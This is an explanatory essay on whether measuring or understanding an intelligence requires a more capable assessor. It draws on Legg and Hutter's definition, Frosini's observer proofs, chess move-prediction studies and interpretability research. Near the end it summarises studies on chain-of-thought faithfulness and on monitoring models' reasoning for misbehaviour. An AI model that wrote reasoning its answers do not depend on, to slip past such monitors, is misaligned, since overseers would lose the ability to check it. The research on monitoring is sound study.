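# Does Measuring an Intelligence Require a Greater One?

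## What is the claim, and what would it mean to measure an intelligence?

Measuring an intelligence means scoring or ranking a person, an animal or a machine by how well it learns, reasons or reaches its goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the modern practice to 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and scored each child against others of the same age. Later researchers tested army recruits, rats, ants and computer programs. Binet could do every task he set. It is harder to say whether people can measure a system that does their tasks better than they do, and a common answer is that they can't.

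That answer combines two claims. The difficulty claim is that a system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent. The assessor claim is that reliable measurement needs an assessor of greater capacity than the system. The system is the person, animal or machine being tested. The assessor is whoever or whatever does the testing, such as one examiner, a committee, a written test with its answer key, or another machine. Capacity includes computing power, memory, knowledge and the distinctions an assessor can draw. In conversation, people often illustrate the claims with a fish that cannot understand the water it swims in, or a simulated observer who cannot inspect the computer running the simulation.

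Both also have scholarly versions. In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, the mathematician Frosini (2008) modelled a world as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and counted an entity as more intelligent the longer it survived. The observer in the model can distinguish only finitely many states of the entity and its surroundings. Under these assumptions, Frosini proved that any sufficiently intelligent entity must look contradictory to the observer, meaning that it does different things at different times in what appears to be the same situation. The situations actually differ in ways that would explain the change, but the observer can't detect those differences. Survival is a crude measure of intelligence, and Frosini grants that some readers will reject the assumptions.

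Mahran (2026) makes a claim related to the assessor claim in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starting from the principle that perception limits judgement. An assessor who cannot tell two things apart cannot grade a system on the difference between them. A system that sees every difference the assessor sees, and others too, can pass for the assessor's equal. Several assessors who notice different things can together detect more differences than any one of them, so Mahran does not conclude that the assessor must be a single greater mind.

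### The argument that joins the two claims

The reasoning behind the assessor claim rarely appears in full. Set out premise by premise, it runs like this:

1. To measure a system, an assessor must tell its better performances from its worse ones.
2. To tell them apart, the assessor must understand what the system does.
3. To understand what the system does, the assessor needs a model at least as rich as the system.
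4. More intelligent systems are richer.

So the assessor must exceed the system.

The premises imply only that the assessor must match the system, so another step is needed to show that it must exceed it. The assessor has to hold the model and also compare performances, remember them and keep score, which requires some extra capacity. That step is easy to accept. The word "richer" is a bigger problem because it could refer to the number of parts a system has, the length of its full description or the number of distinctions it draws. The argument works only if "richer" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4.

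The difficulty claim needs only the last two premises. If understanding a system takes a model as rich as the system, and more intelligent systems are richer, then understanding gets harder as intelligence grows. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a general argument for premise 3. But somebody could accept all of this and still reject the assessor claim, by denying that an assessor must understand what a system does in order to tell its good performances from its bad ones. A timekeeper at a race, for example, doesn't need to know physiology. Whether measuring intelligence is like timing a race depends a good deal on what "measure" means.

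### Four things "measure" can mean

Suppose a club chess player watches two grandmasters play a long match. She could be trying to do any of four things, and they make very different demands on her.

If she wants to rank the two, she needs to know the rules and count the wins. If the match is long enough to even out luck, her ranking will be as good as a world champion's, though she could not have found most of the moves. She will then know which is better, but not by how much. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between comparative concepts, such as "warmer" or "more intelligent", and quantitative ones, such as temperature or IQ. In practice, a comparison can be clear even when the quantity is hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, scores each model by the length of task, timed on human experts,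 at which it would expect the model to succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI observed that the model was plainly better than its predecessors, but that it was hard to say how much better.

Or she might want to prove a floor, a level the player can certainly reach. One game can be enough. If a grandmaster announces a forced mate in six and plays it, the club player can check every line against the rules, which is far easier than finding the mate. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) likewise argue that an AI system's success proves it can do at least that much. They add that it is often unclear how far an ability shown in one setting will carry over to another.

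A ceiling is harder to prove, because a failure can have causes other than a lack of ability. A grandmaster who doesn't play a winning move may have been tired, short of time, or saving the idea for a later opponent. Watching more games makes some of these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security in which a low score reflected the testers' method as much as the model. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. A second team then gave the same model better "scaffolding", the surrounding software that supplies tools and a way of working, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

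But systems do have ceilings, and people far weaker than a system sometimes know where they are. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's world-champion-level chess computer, would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed, unless engineers reworked it. An engineer who would have lost to Deep Blue within thirty moves could be sure of this from knowing how IBM had built it, but could never have learned it by watching the machine play.

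Finally, the club player might want to explain how the grandmasters play, including why one of them made a quiet rook move at a particular moment and what would have tempted that grandmaster to do something else. She is poorly equipped to do this, and more calculation may not help. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) cites studies in which weaker players relied more on searching through possible moves, and stronger players on recognising familiar configurations of pieces. If she tries to reconstruct a grandmaster's choice by search, she may find the right move by a process the grandmaster didn't use.

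The four-premise argument is most plausible for this last task and weakest for ranking, where the club player does well with hardly any understanding of the play. But she has a great advantage because the rules of chess settle who has won. If the two grandmasters had written rival essays on the same position, with no game to decide between them, she would have had to judge their reasoning, and premise 2 would look much stronger.

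### Repeatable results and the right results

The assessor claim is about "reliable" measurement, a word testers use more narrowly than most people do. A test is reliable if it is repeatable, so that the same individual gets about the same score on another occasion or from another examiner. It is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. In Chen's example, a stopwatch gives very repeatable times over 100 metres, but those times would be a hopeless definition of intelligence.

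IQ tests show that a test can give consistent scores without measuring intelligence accurately. Legg and Hutter count them among the most stable tests in psychology, and scores predict academic performance well. Yet average scores rose by 5 to 25 points a generation over the twentieth century, a trend named after the researcher James Flynn. Chen reports that many scholars doubt that intelligence itself rose so fast. The gap between consistency and accuracy can be larger for machines. An AI system may score well because its training data contained material much like the test. Chen also notes that researchers have built programs solely to solve IQ problems, and such a program could get the same score every time and still be unable to do anything else.

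An assessor needs little ability to check a test's reliability, since giving the test again is enough. Checking its validity requires independent evidence of the thing measured. Binet had such evidence because he could see how the children later did at school. Choosing the evidence is already awkward for animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. For a system that surpasses its assessors in most things, it is not obvious what evidence they could use. If the assessor claim is right at all, it is more likely to be right about validity than about reliability.

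### A definition without an examiner

Validity also requires some agreement about what intelligence is. Chen compares six definitions in current use, based on IQ scores, complex problem-solving, the pursuit of reward, adaptation to an environment, efficiency in learning and the ability to predict. Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to define intelligence mathematically. They condensed the definitions psychologists had offered into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

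In their scheme an agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nearly any puzzle, game or examination fits this mould. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, with each environment's rewards limited so that they never add up to more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is then

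Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, in the sense of computing its probabilities.

The remaining symbol, K(μ), is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny complexity, because a program of a line or two can print a zero a trillion times. But no short program can print a string of the same length that begins 111010110000010 and continues without any pattern, because the program would in effect have to contain the string. Most long strings are like this, because there are far more long strings than short programs.

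In the formula, every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter had to weight the environments somehow, since there are infinitely many, and they favored simple ones because intelligent reasoners favor simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. As a result of this weighting, Deep Blue, which plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, scores below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

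Nobody can calculate Υ, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. A tester can only approximate that complexity and try the agent on a finite sample of environments. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure program length, and Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution to this. They present Υ as a definition and treat practical testing as a separate problem.

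Even so, the definition is a problem for premise 2. An agent's score in each environment is a sum of rewards, and an assessor who can run the environment can add them up without knowing how the agent earned them. The difficulty claim has somewhat more support. Legg and Hutter could rank very simple agents from their designs alone, since an agent that remembers two steps back will generally do better than one that remembers a single step. They say that more complex agents are usually difficult to rank by theory.

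### Turing on the observer

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to an observer. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing had doubted that this could be done. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if the behaviour has little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". So a machine that printed patternless strings would baffle us, but we would not consider it intelligent for that.

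Turing tied the remark to an experiment. A rather poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out moves from written rules. The player may find it hard to tell which one it is. Even if the player took the paper machine's moves for thought, anyone who had read the rules would see them as clerical work.

Taken as psychology, this is a warning that stronger assessors may underrate a system because they can see how it works. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) attributes to Turing the view that experts tend to deny intelligence to machines, which would help to explain why he chose average people to judge his later test. Temtsin and Bartneck quote his 1952 requirement that the jury not be expert about machines.

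If the remark were a definition, the difficulty claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about systems from it. Anything we came to understand would stop counting as intelligent, so a machine could lose its intelligence just because somebody published its plans. The difficulty claim can be informative only if intelligence means something other than our failure to understand a system.

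In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) take a middle course, keeping the observer but specifying exactly who it is. They take their model from the theory of randomness. A coin toss is random enough to settle who goes first in a game if the person calling it has only eyesight to go on, but not if the caller has sensors and a computer fast enough to work out how the coin will land. They argue that, similarly, calling a model intelligent is meaningful only relative to a stated class of evaluators, and that people who put more resources into a model should put more into evaluating it. Their framework makes the assessor claim precise but does not show that it is true, and they left for later work any proven bounds on how many examples an evaluator needs compared with the model it tests.

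## Does a system become harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent?

People usually defend the fourth premise, that more intelligent systems are richer, by appealing to prediction, and rarely by counting parts or measuring descriptions. An assessor who understood a system in detail could predict what it would do next, so if more intelligent systems are harder to predict, they are probably harder to understand too.

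*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, argues that people can't predict every move of a machine that plays chess better than they do. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves themselves and do as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to give up being able to predict its moves. The essay is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than his own. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

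*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out.

The argument also has a gradual version, in which a system should become harder to predict as it becomes more intelligent. To act well in a complicated world, a system needs a good model of that world. More intelligent systems have better models, and anyone predicting one has to work out what its model will lead it to do. But the conclusion doesn't follow when the assessor already knows the right answer. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may say that seven times eight is 54, 56 or 63, while a child who has learned them will say 56. The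 second child is easier to predict despite having the better model of arithmetic.

Yampolskiy's proof has a different weakness, which is that someone could predict a system perfectly without understanding it. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether somebody could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program on paper. In principle somebody could, because the program determined the moves. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so a clerk working through one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. With enough time, the clerk would predict every move and play as well as Deep Blue, as the proof requires. But the clerk would only be copying the machine's calculations, and might still know nothing about chess or why the moves were good.

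The proof also covers only perfect prediction of a system more intelligent than the predictor, so it doesn't show whether a dog is harder to understand than an ant. Yampolskiy grants that a person may predict even a superintelligence better than chance, and offers a testable rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted.

### Predicting chess players

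Chess is a good test because millions of players of known strength have left records of their moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took games from the website Lichess, where the average player had a rating of 1525, and sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Each band supplied about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out openings, which players often know by heart, and moves made with almost no time on the clock. They then tested how well several programs could predict the human's moves.

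Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible continuations, and the researchers could weaken it by restricting how far ahead it looked. Leela learns by playing against itself, so they could use copies saved early and late in its training. They built a third program, Maia, from the same kind of neural network as Leela but trained it on human games, with a separate network for each band of players. These are some of the results:

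| Predictor | Rating of the players it predicted best | Accuracy on those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, late version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

If Yampolskiy's rule of thumb were right, weak predictors would do best on weak players. Leela follows that pattern, though most of its versions did nearly as well on one rating band as on another. But Stockfish predicted stronger humans better at every search depth, even when it could barely look ahead. Each Maia network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated ones. No network trained on weaker players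 did that badly at predicting stronger ones.

This is probably because good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. Often a position has only one good move, such as recapturing a piece, and all the programs predicted moves more accurately in such positions. Strong players find the good move more often than weak players, who go wrong in many different ways.

Newer programs show a similar trend. *Otter* (2026), a network that also uses the earlier moves and the clock, predicted 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4% by players in the 1900s, with a slight drop to 56.8% from 2000 upwards. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports that accuracy generally rises with rating, and attributes this to stronger players being more consistent. But *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a much simpler method, which learns which moves tend to follow which, and its accuracy fell most for novices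 and experts. So predicting experts may require a program that can detect what makes their moves good. That gives the assessor claim some support, because the predictor needs some grasp of the game, but it doesn't show that the predictor has to be the better player.

All the players in these tests are human, while the argument from Deep Blue is about systems stronger than any human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often their programs chose the same move as one another, which gives some evidence about those systems. The Maia network trained on 1100-rated players, who are well below the Lichess average, chose the same move as an early version of Leela 32% of the time. As Leela got stronger, this rose to 39%, 48%, 54% and finally 57%. An early Leela moves more or less at random, so no predictor does well against it. As Leela learned, its moves became easier to predict, even for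 a network trained on weak players.

Stockfish at depth 15, the strongest engine in the study by its makers' account, agreed with that final Leela only 47% of the time. It predicted Leela's moves less well than the Maia model of 1100-rated humans did, although it plays far better chess than those humans. Maia does have the advantage of sharing Leela's basic design. This complicates both the assessor claim and the difficulty claim, because it suggests that being similar to a system can help an assessor more than being stronger. Extra calculation can even make predictions less accurate. When the researchers let Maia search ahead before predicting a human's move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

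None of this refutes the original argument about Deep Blue. If an assessor has a 57% chance of predicting each move, independently of the others, the chance of predicting ten in a row is less than one in 250. Much of the difference between a good player and a great one presumably lies in the moves the assessor misses. But a system's lead in strength over its assessor can grow even as the assessor becomes able to predict a larger share of its moves.

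Seeing more of a system's behavior also makes it easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining Maia on at least 5,000 of one person's games improved its predictions of that person by 4 to 5 percentage points. Retraining on about 1,000 games made no useful difference. More recent methods need only about 20 games because they start from players with similar styles. An assessor can therefore get better at predicting a system by studying similar ones.

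### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

The same writers who stress that a stronger player's moves are unpredictable also point out that the result is usually predictable. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a weak player can mean by believing that Garry Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". In any position, Yudkowsky would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only the result he expects, which is a win for Kasparov.

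He compares it to riding to the airport with a friend who is driving through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would predict the same thing if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different.

This confidence about the result comes from more than your uncertain guesses about the moves, as a thought experiment on Arbital shows. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. At every turn, you give each possible move the same probability for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and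 that your position is worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue would make you more hopeful, because you would conclude that it had picked a bad move by chance.

You also know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win, which your list of probabilities leaves out. This is a rough understanding of the machine, and it becomes more useful as the machine gets better. A weak chess program also tries to win, but knowing this doesn't help you much to predict how its games will end. As a system's ability grows, an assessor may become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result. If so, the claim that systems become harder to understand as they become more intelligent is true for predicting moves but false for predicting results.

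However, predicting the result requires knowing the system's goals and abilities. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The evidence of Kasparov's ability is a long record of wins, so somebody must already have measured it. It also matters a great deal that everyone knows he is trying to win. If a capable system's goals are unknown, the assessor may be unable to predict either its steps or the result.

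Even then, the assessor can still infer something. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Superconducting cables would suggest that the builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, and a lot of good engineering would suggest that they were very intelligent. Yampolskiy collects similar suggestions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that one could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent systems from the values of the people who made them, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics at least rule out some futures. These predictions are broad, and Bostrom's depends on the makers having succeeded in passing on their values.

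A system can also act unpredictably and produce a predictable result without being intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you know what the temperature of the room will be, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. An engineer can understand everything about how the thermostat works, but the unpredictability remains because it comes from the surroundings.

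Greater ability can also make a system's actions themselves predictable. Arbital notes that the usual argument fails in a simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no system can surprise people by playing better than they thought possible. A beginner might put the next mark anywhere, but you can often say which square a perfect player will choose.

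A system can baffle people without being more capable than they are. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital entry on programs that look for solutions in places where humans find it hard to look. Such a program could be less competent than a human overall and still do things nobody expected, so its strange behaviour would be poor evidence of intelligence.

### Frosini's limited observer

Frosini proves in only a few steps that a long-lived entity, which counts as intelligent in his sense, must look contradictory to a limited observer. The proof does not depend on the observer's skill at any task.

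Suppose the observer can distinguish 20 states of the entity, counting its absence as one, and 50 states of its surroundings. That makes 1,000 possible combinations, so if the entity survives for more than 1,000 steps, the observer must see some combination at least twice. Frosini assumes that the same combination always leads to the same next state of the surroundings. If the entity were never contradictory, the same combination would also always lead to the same next state of the entity. Whatever followed the first appearance of the combination would then follow the second, including another appearance of it, and the entity would repeat the same cycle for ever. But Frosini assumes that the entity has a finite life. So at some point the same combination must have led to two different next states of the entity, which makes it look contradictory to this observer.

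The limit depends on the observer. An observer who could distinguish twice as many states of both the entity and its surroundings would have 4,000 combinations, and might find nothing odd in an entity that baffled the first observer. This supports a relative version of the difficulty claim, in which a system becomes hard to follow once following it requires more distinctions than a particular assessor can draw.

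The problem is that the proof works equally well for a light bulb. Suppose an observer can see only whether the bulb is lit, in a room that never changes. For thousands of hours, each lit state is followed by another. Then the bulb burns out. The same perceived state has led to two different results, so the bulb is contradictory, and it has survived far beyond the observer's limit. An observer who could see the filament getting thinner would not be surprised.

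Frosini anticipates the objection that things can last without being intelligent, such as a giant sequoia that outlives a man or a pendulum that never stops. He replies that survival measures intelligence only in a suitable model, where the dangers are the problems we think intelligence solves. For example, we would test a chess player by her opponents' attacks, not by her resistance to disease. That is reasonable, but it means that the link to intelligence comes from the choice of model, since the proof applies to anything that lasts.

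Frosini's computer experiments have a similar weakness. In one, a player chooses a fixed sequence of nine guesses about whether the next card in a shuffled pack of ten will be higher or lower. Frosini tried every sequence against every possible order of the pack. The best sequence got all nine guesses right in 50,521 of the 3,628,800 orders, or about 1.4%. A player who wins with more orders than that must have changed sequences at some point, although the observer saw no difference between one game and the next.

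In another experiment, simulated people met a series of partners and either co-operated or didn't, and some changed their stance along the way. Frosini set the chance of a change so that about half of the people would be inconsistent, and in all 100 runs the most successful person was inconsistent. In a third experiment, he compared 100 simulated investors who always did the same thing at a given share price with 100 who were free to vary. The best of the free group came out ahead in 29 of 50 trials, and the best of the consistent group never did.

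But the people in the second experiment changed their stance at random, and the investors bought and sold at random, so the winners were lucky rather than clever. Frosini shows that a player who varies their behaviour can do better than one who doesn't, at least when many players try and we count only the best. An observer who inferred a deep strategy from a winner's inconsistency would be wrong.

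### Systems that are hard to understand and not intelligent

Some systems are hard to understand even though they are very small and have no intelligence. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries. In 1989 two programmers found a machine of this size that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Only in 2024 did a group of collaborators prove that no other machine of this size runs longer before stopping. The proof took so long because some of these machines run forever in patterns that make it very hard to prove they never stop.

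Rule 110 is simpler still. It is a row of cells, each black or white, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A table of eight entries describes the rule completely. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. So although the rule is easy to apply, no general method can predict what it will eventually do.

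The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for processes that nobody can predict faster than by going through every step. *The limited upside of interpretability* illustrates the idea by contrasting astronomy with ecology. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working out every day in between. Ecologists usually have no such shortcut, and may have to wait and see which species invade a lake. A process can be irreducible even if it follows exact rules from a known starting point.

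The essay applies this to future AI systems and argues that the best way to find out what a complex one will do in a given environment is to run it there. If so, studying its internal workings in fine detail will not reliably predict its behavior. But the essay allows that coarse predictions can work where detailed ones fail. The gas laws relate a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules, and foresters can roughly predict the mix of trees in a wood without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described more coarsely. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about AlphaZero, the chess program that Leela imitates: someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, though nobody can predict its moves without running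 it.

The ecologists quoted in the essay also conjecture that predictions of ecological systems get worse as the systems become more complex, but only up to a threshold, which may be quite low. If minds are similar, a worm's might already be past the threshold, in which case a human's would not be much harder to predict in detail.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but for decades they could not use it to predict the worm's behaviour, partly because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change its effect. By most standards the worm is much less intelligent than a dog, yet a dog's owner can predict much of what the dog will do this evening, at least as far as walks and meals, without such a map.

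With the worm, the difficulty might lie in missing data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system without that problem. The system was a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording could record everything that happened in it, and engineers already knew how it worked. In one experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time, as researchers study the effects of damage to part of a brain, and found that some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others. Calling one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be an understandable mistake, because the transistors do simple jobs that have nothing to do with any particular game. The methods found structure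 in the data but did not recover how the chip processes information.

Neuroscientists' tools did not explain a chip that could play only as well as its programs allowed, though people who had the chip's design understood it. Whether an assessor understands a system depends a good deal on the assessor's concepts and kind of access.

The reverse case, in which ability grows without the system becoming any richer, matters more for premise 4. A Stockfish that looks one step ahead and a Stockfish that looks fifteen ahead are the same program with one number changed. The second is much stronger, but its description is hardly longer, so the two are almost equally rich in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, and a programmer who understands the first also understands the second. The second does more calculation for each move, so predicting its moves by hand would take far more work. Premise 4 can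 therefore be true if "richer" refers to calculation and false if it refers to the length of the description. But premise 3, that an assessor needs a model as rich as the system, is not obviously plausible in the sense of calculation, since the programmer's short model of Stockfish explains both versions.

### Size, training and ability in neural networks

Engineers write a program like Stockfish largely by hand, but a neural network acquires most of its abilities in training, and nobody writes down how it uses them. Two natural guesses need checking separately: that a stronger network is a bigger one, and that a bigger network is harder to understand.

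In chess, greater ability often comes without greater size. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict human moves. Their smallest main version, with 5 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, was right 55.4% of the time. GPT-3.5, a general language model with 175 billion parameters, was right 53.7% of the time on the same test. They also compared two networks for the chess program Leela, both choosing moves without searching ahead. The network with their new design was slightly smaller than the one with the older design (191 million parameters against 195 million) but rated nearly 280 points higher (2374 against 2096).

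The same change of design made the network easier to study. Its internal signals belong to particular squares of the board, and researchers can see which ones. Many of the features that Monroe and colleagues found correspond to ideas that chess players have named, such as forks and pins. Others made no sense when the researchers looked only at the positions that triggered them most strongly, but became clear once they looked at the individual squares. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they looked for the features only in Maia-3, which imitates people, not in the stronger network they made for Leela. So the work shows that one design can improve both strength and intelligibility, but not that the stronger network is as easy to understand as the human-like one.

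Studies from 2023 tested more directly whether explanations get worse as networks grow, and their results conflicted. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what made each neuron in a smaller model respond. They then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and scored it by how well the prediction matched the real activity. Most scores were low, and they tended to fall as the model being explained got bigger. But scores improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. The decline could mean that large models are harder to explain, or just that their neurons don't suit one-sentence explanations.

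In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that larger and more accurate image networks were neither harder nor easier to interpret. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit of a network and images that did not, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Across more than 130,000 answers about nine networks, people did no better with the larger, more accurate networks than with GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

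A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, but this helps explain the answer only if the answer depends on that reasoning. To test this, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it and checked whether the final answer changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). On most tasks, the answers of larger and more capable models depended less on the written reasoning. Part of the reason may be that a large model can often answer an easy question without the written steps, as an adult can recall seven times eight without working it out. If so, the reasoning would be more informative on problems hard enough to need it.

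Later work with models trained to reason at length fits that explanation better than it fits a simple decline. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well one model could detect certain kinds of behaviour in another, including misbehaviour, by reading its reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not make reasoning noticeably harder to monitor at the scale they studied. They also found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing. Since the two models had roughly equal ability, the larger one was harder to follow because of its size, or the brevity that size allows.

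Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines a different kind of unpredictability. Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into a systematic part, such as a mistake a model makes every time, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. They call the varying share of the error "incoherence". The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures were. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger, more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

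This is weaker evidence for the difficulty claim than it sounds, because incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variation, not the amount. Suppose a small model has an error score of 40, with 50% from variation, and a large one has a score of 10, with 80% from variation. The large model is more incoherent, but its answers vary less overall, contributing 8 points of error against the small model's 20. An assessor who knows the right answers will predict the large model more successfully, but will find it harder to say how it will fail when it does. That matters a lot to anyone worried about rare accidents, but little for ranking the two models.

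Taken together, these studies suggest no steady trend in either direction. Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, proposed a curve with several bends, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019). Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder, because their concepts are half-formed and don't correspond to anything clear. As ability increases further, the concepts become crisper and closer to the ones people use, so the models get easier to understand. Beyond human ability, models may rely on concepts that people don't have, which would make them harder to understand again.

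The chess results roughly fit the middle of that curve. Early Leela was close to random, later versions agreed more and more with a network trained on people, and Maia-3 contained forks and pins. The image networks fit less well. If Olah is right, nine years of improvement after GoogLeNet should have made their concepts crisper, unless they had already reached the top of the curve. The final fall matters most to the claim that more intelligent systems are harder to understand, and it is also the hardest part to test. A researcher who finds a feature with no human name in a very strong network has to decide whether it is a new concept, a confused one left over from training, or an ordinary one that the researcher's tools have failed to show clearly.

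## Must an explainer be more complex than what it explains?

According to premise 3, an assessor who wants to understand a system needs a model at least as rich as the system. The best-known argument for this is in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He made the stronger claim that an explainer must be more complex than whatever it explains. If so, no brain can fully explain itself or another equally complex brain.

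Hayek thought that we explain an event by building a model of it in the brain out of parts whose behaviour we already know. With a good model, we can name the conditions that produced the event and work out what would have happened if one of them had been different. He argued that building a model is a kind of classification. In his theory of perception, a nerve impulse acquires a quality such as redness or loudness only when the brain classifies it, and its class depends on what other impulses it sets off. A model combines many of these classifications. So if a classifier has to be more complex than the things it classifies, an explainer has to be more complex than the things it explains.

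Hayek supported the claim about classifiers with the example of a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for every length it can tell apart.

### Counting the sorter's responses

Suppose a machine sorts parcels by whether they are heavy, whether they are fragile and whether they are going abroad. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the machine classifies it, so a parcel scores three. He measured the machine's complexity by the number of kinds of object it must treat differently. Each yes-or-no heading doubles that number, so the machine scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With 10 headings it would score 1,024, and with 20, more than a million.

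But the parcel's score describes one parcel, while the machine's covers every parcel it might receive. If we counted kinds on both sides, there would be eight kinds of parcel and eight responses. Hayek also counted only the properties by which the machine sorts, deliberately ignoring the parcel's contents. The machine might consist of three sensors and three flaps, and the parcel might contain a laptop. So his comparison doesn't show that the machine is more complex than the parcel in any ordinary sense.

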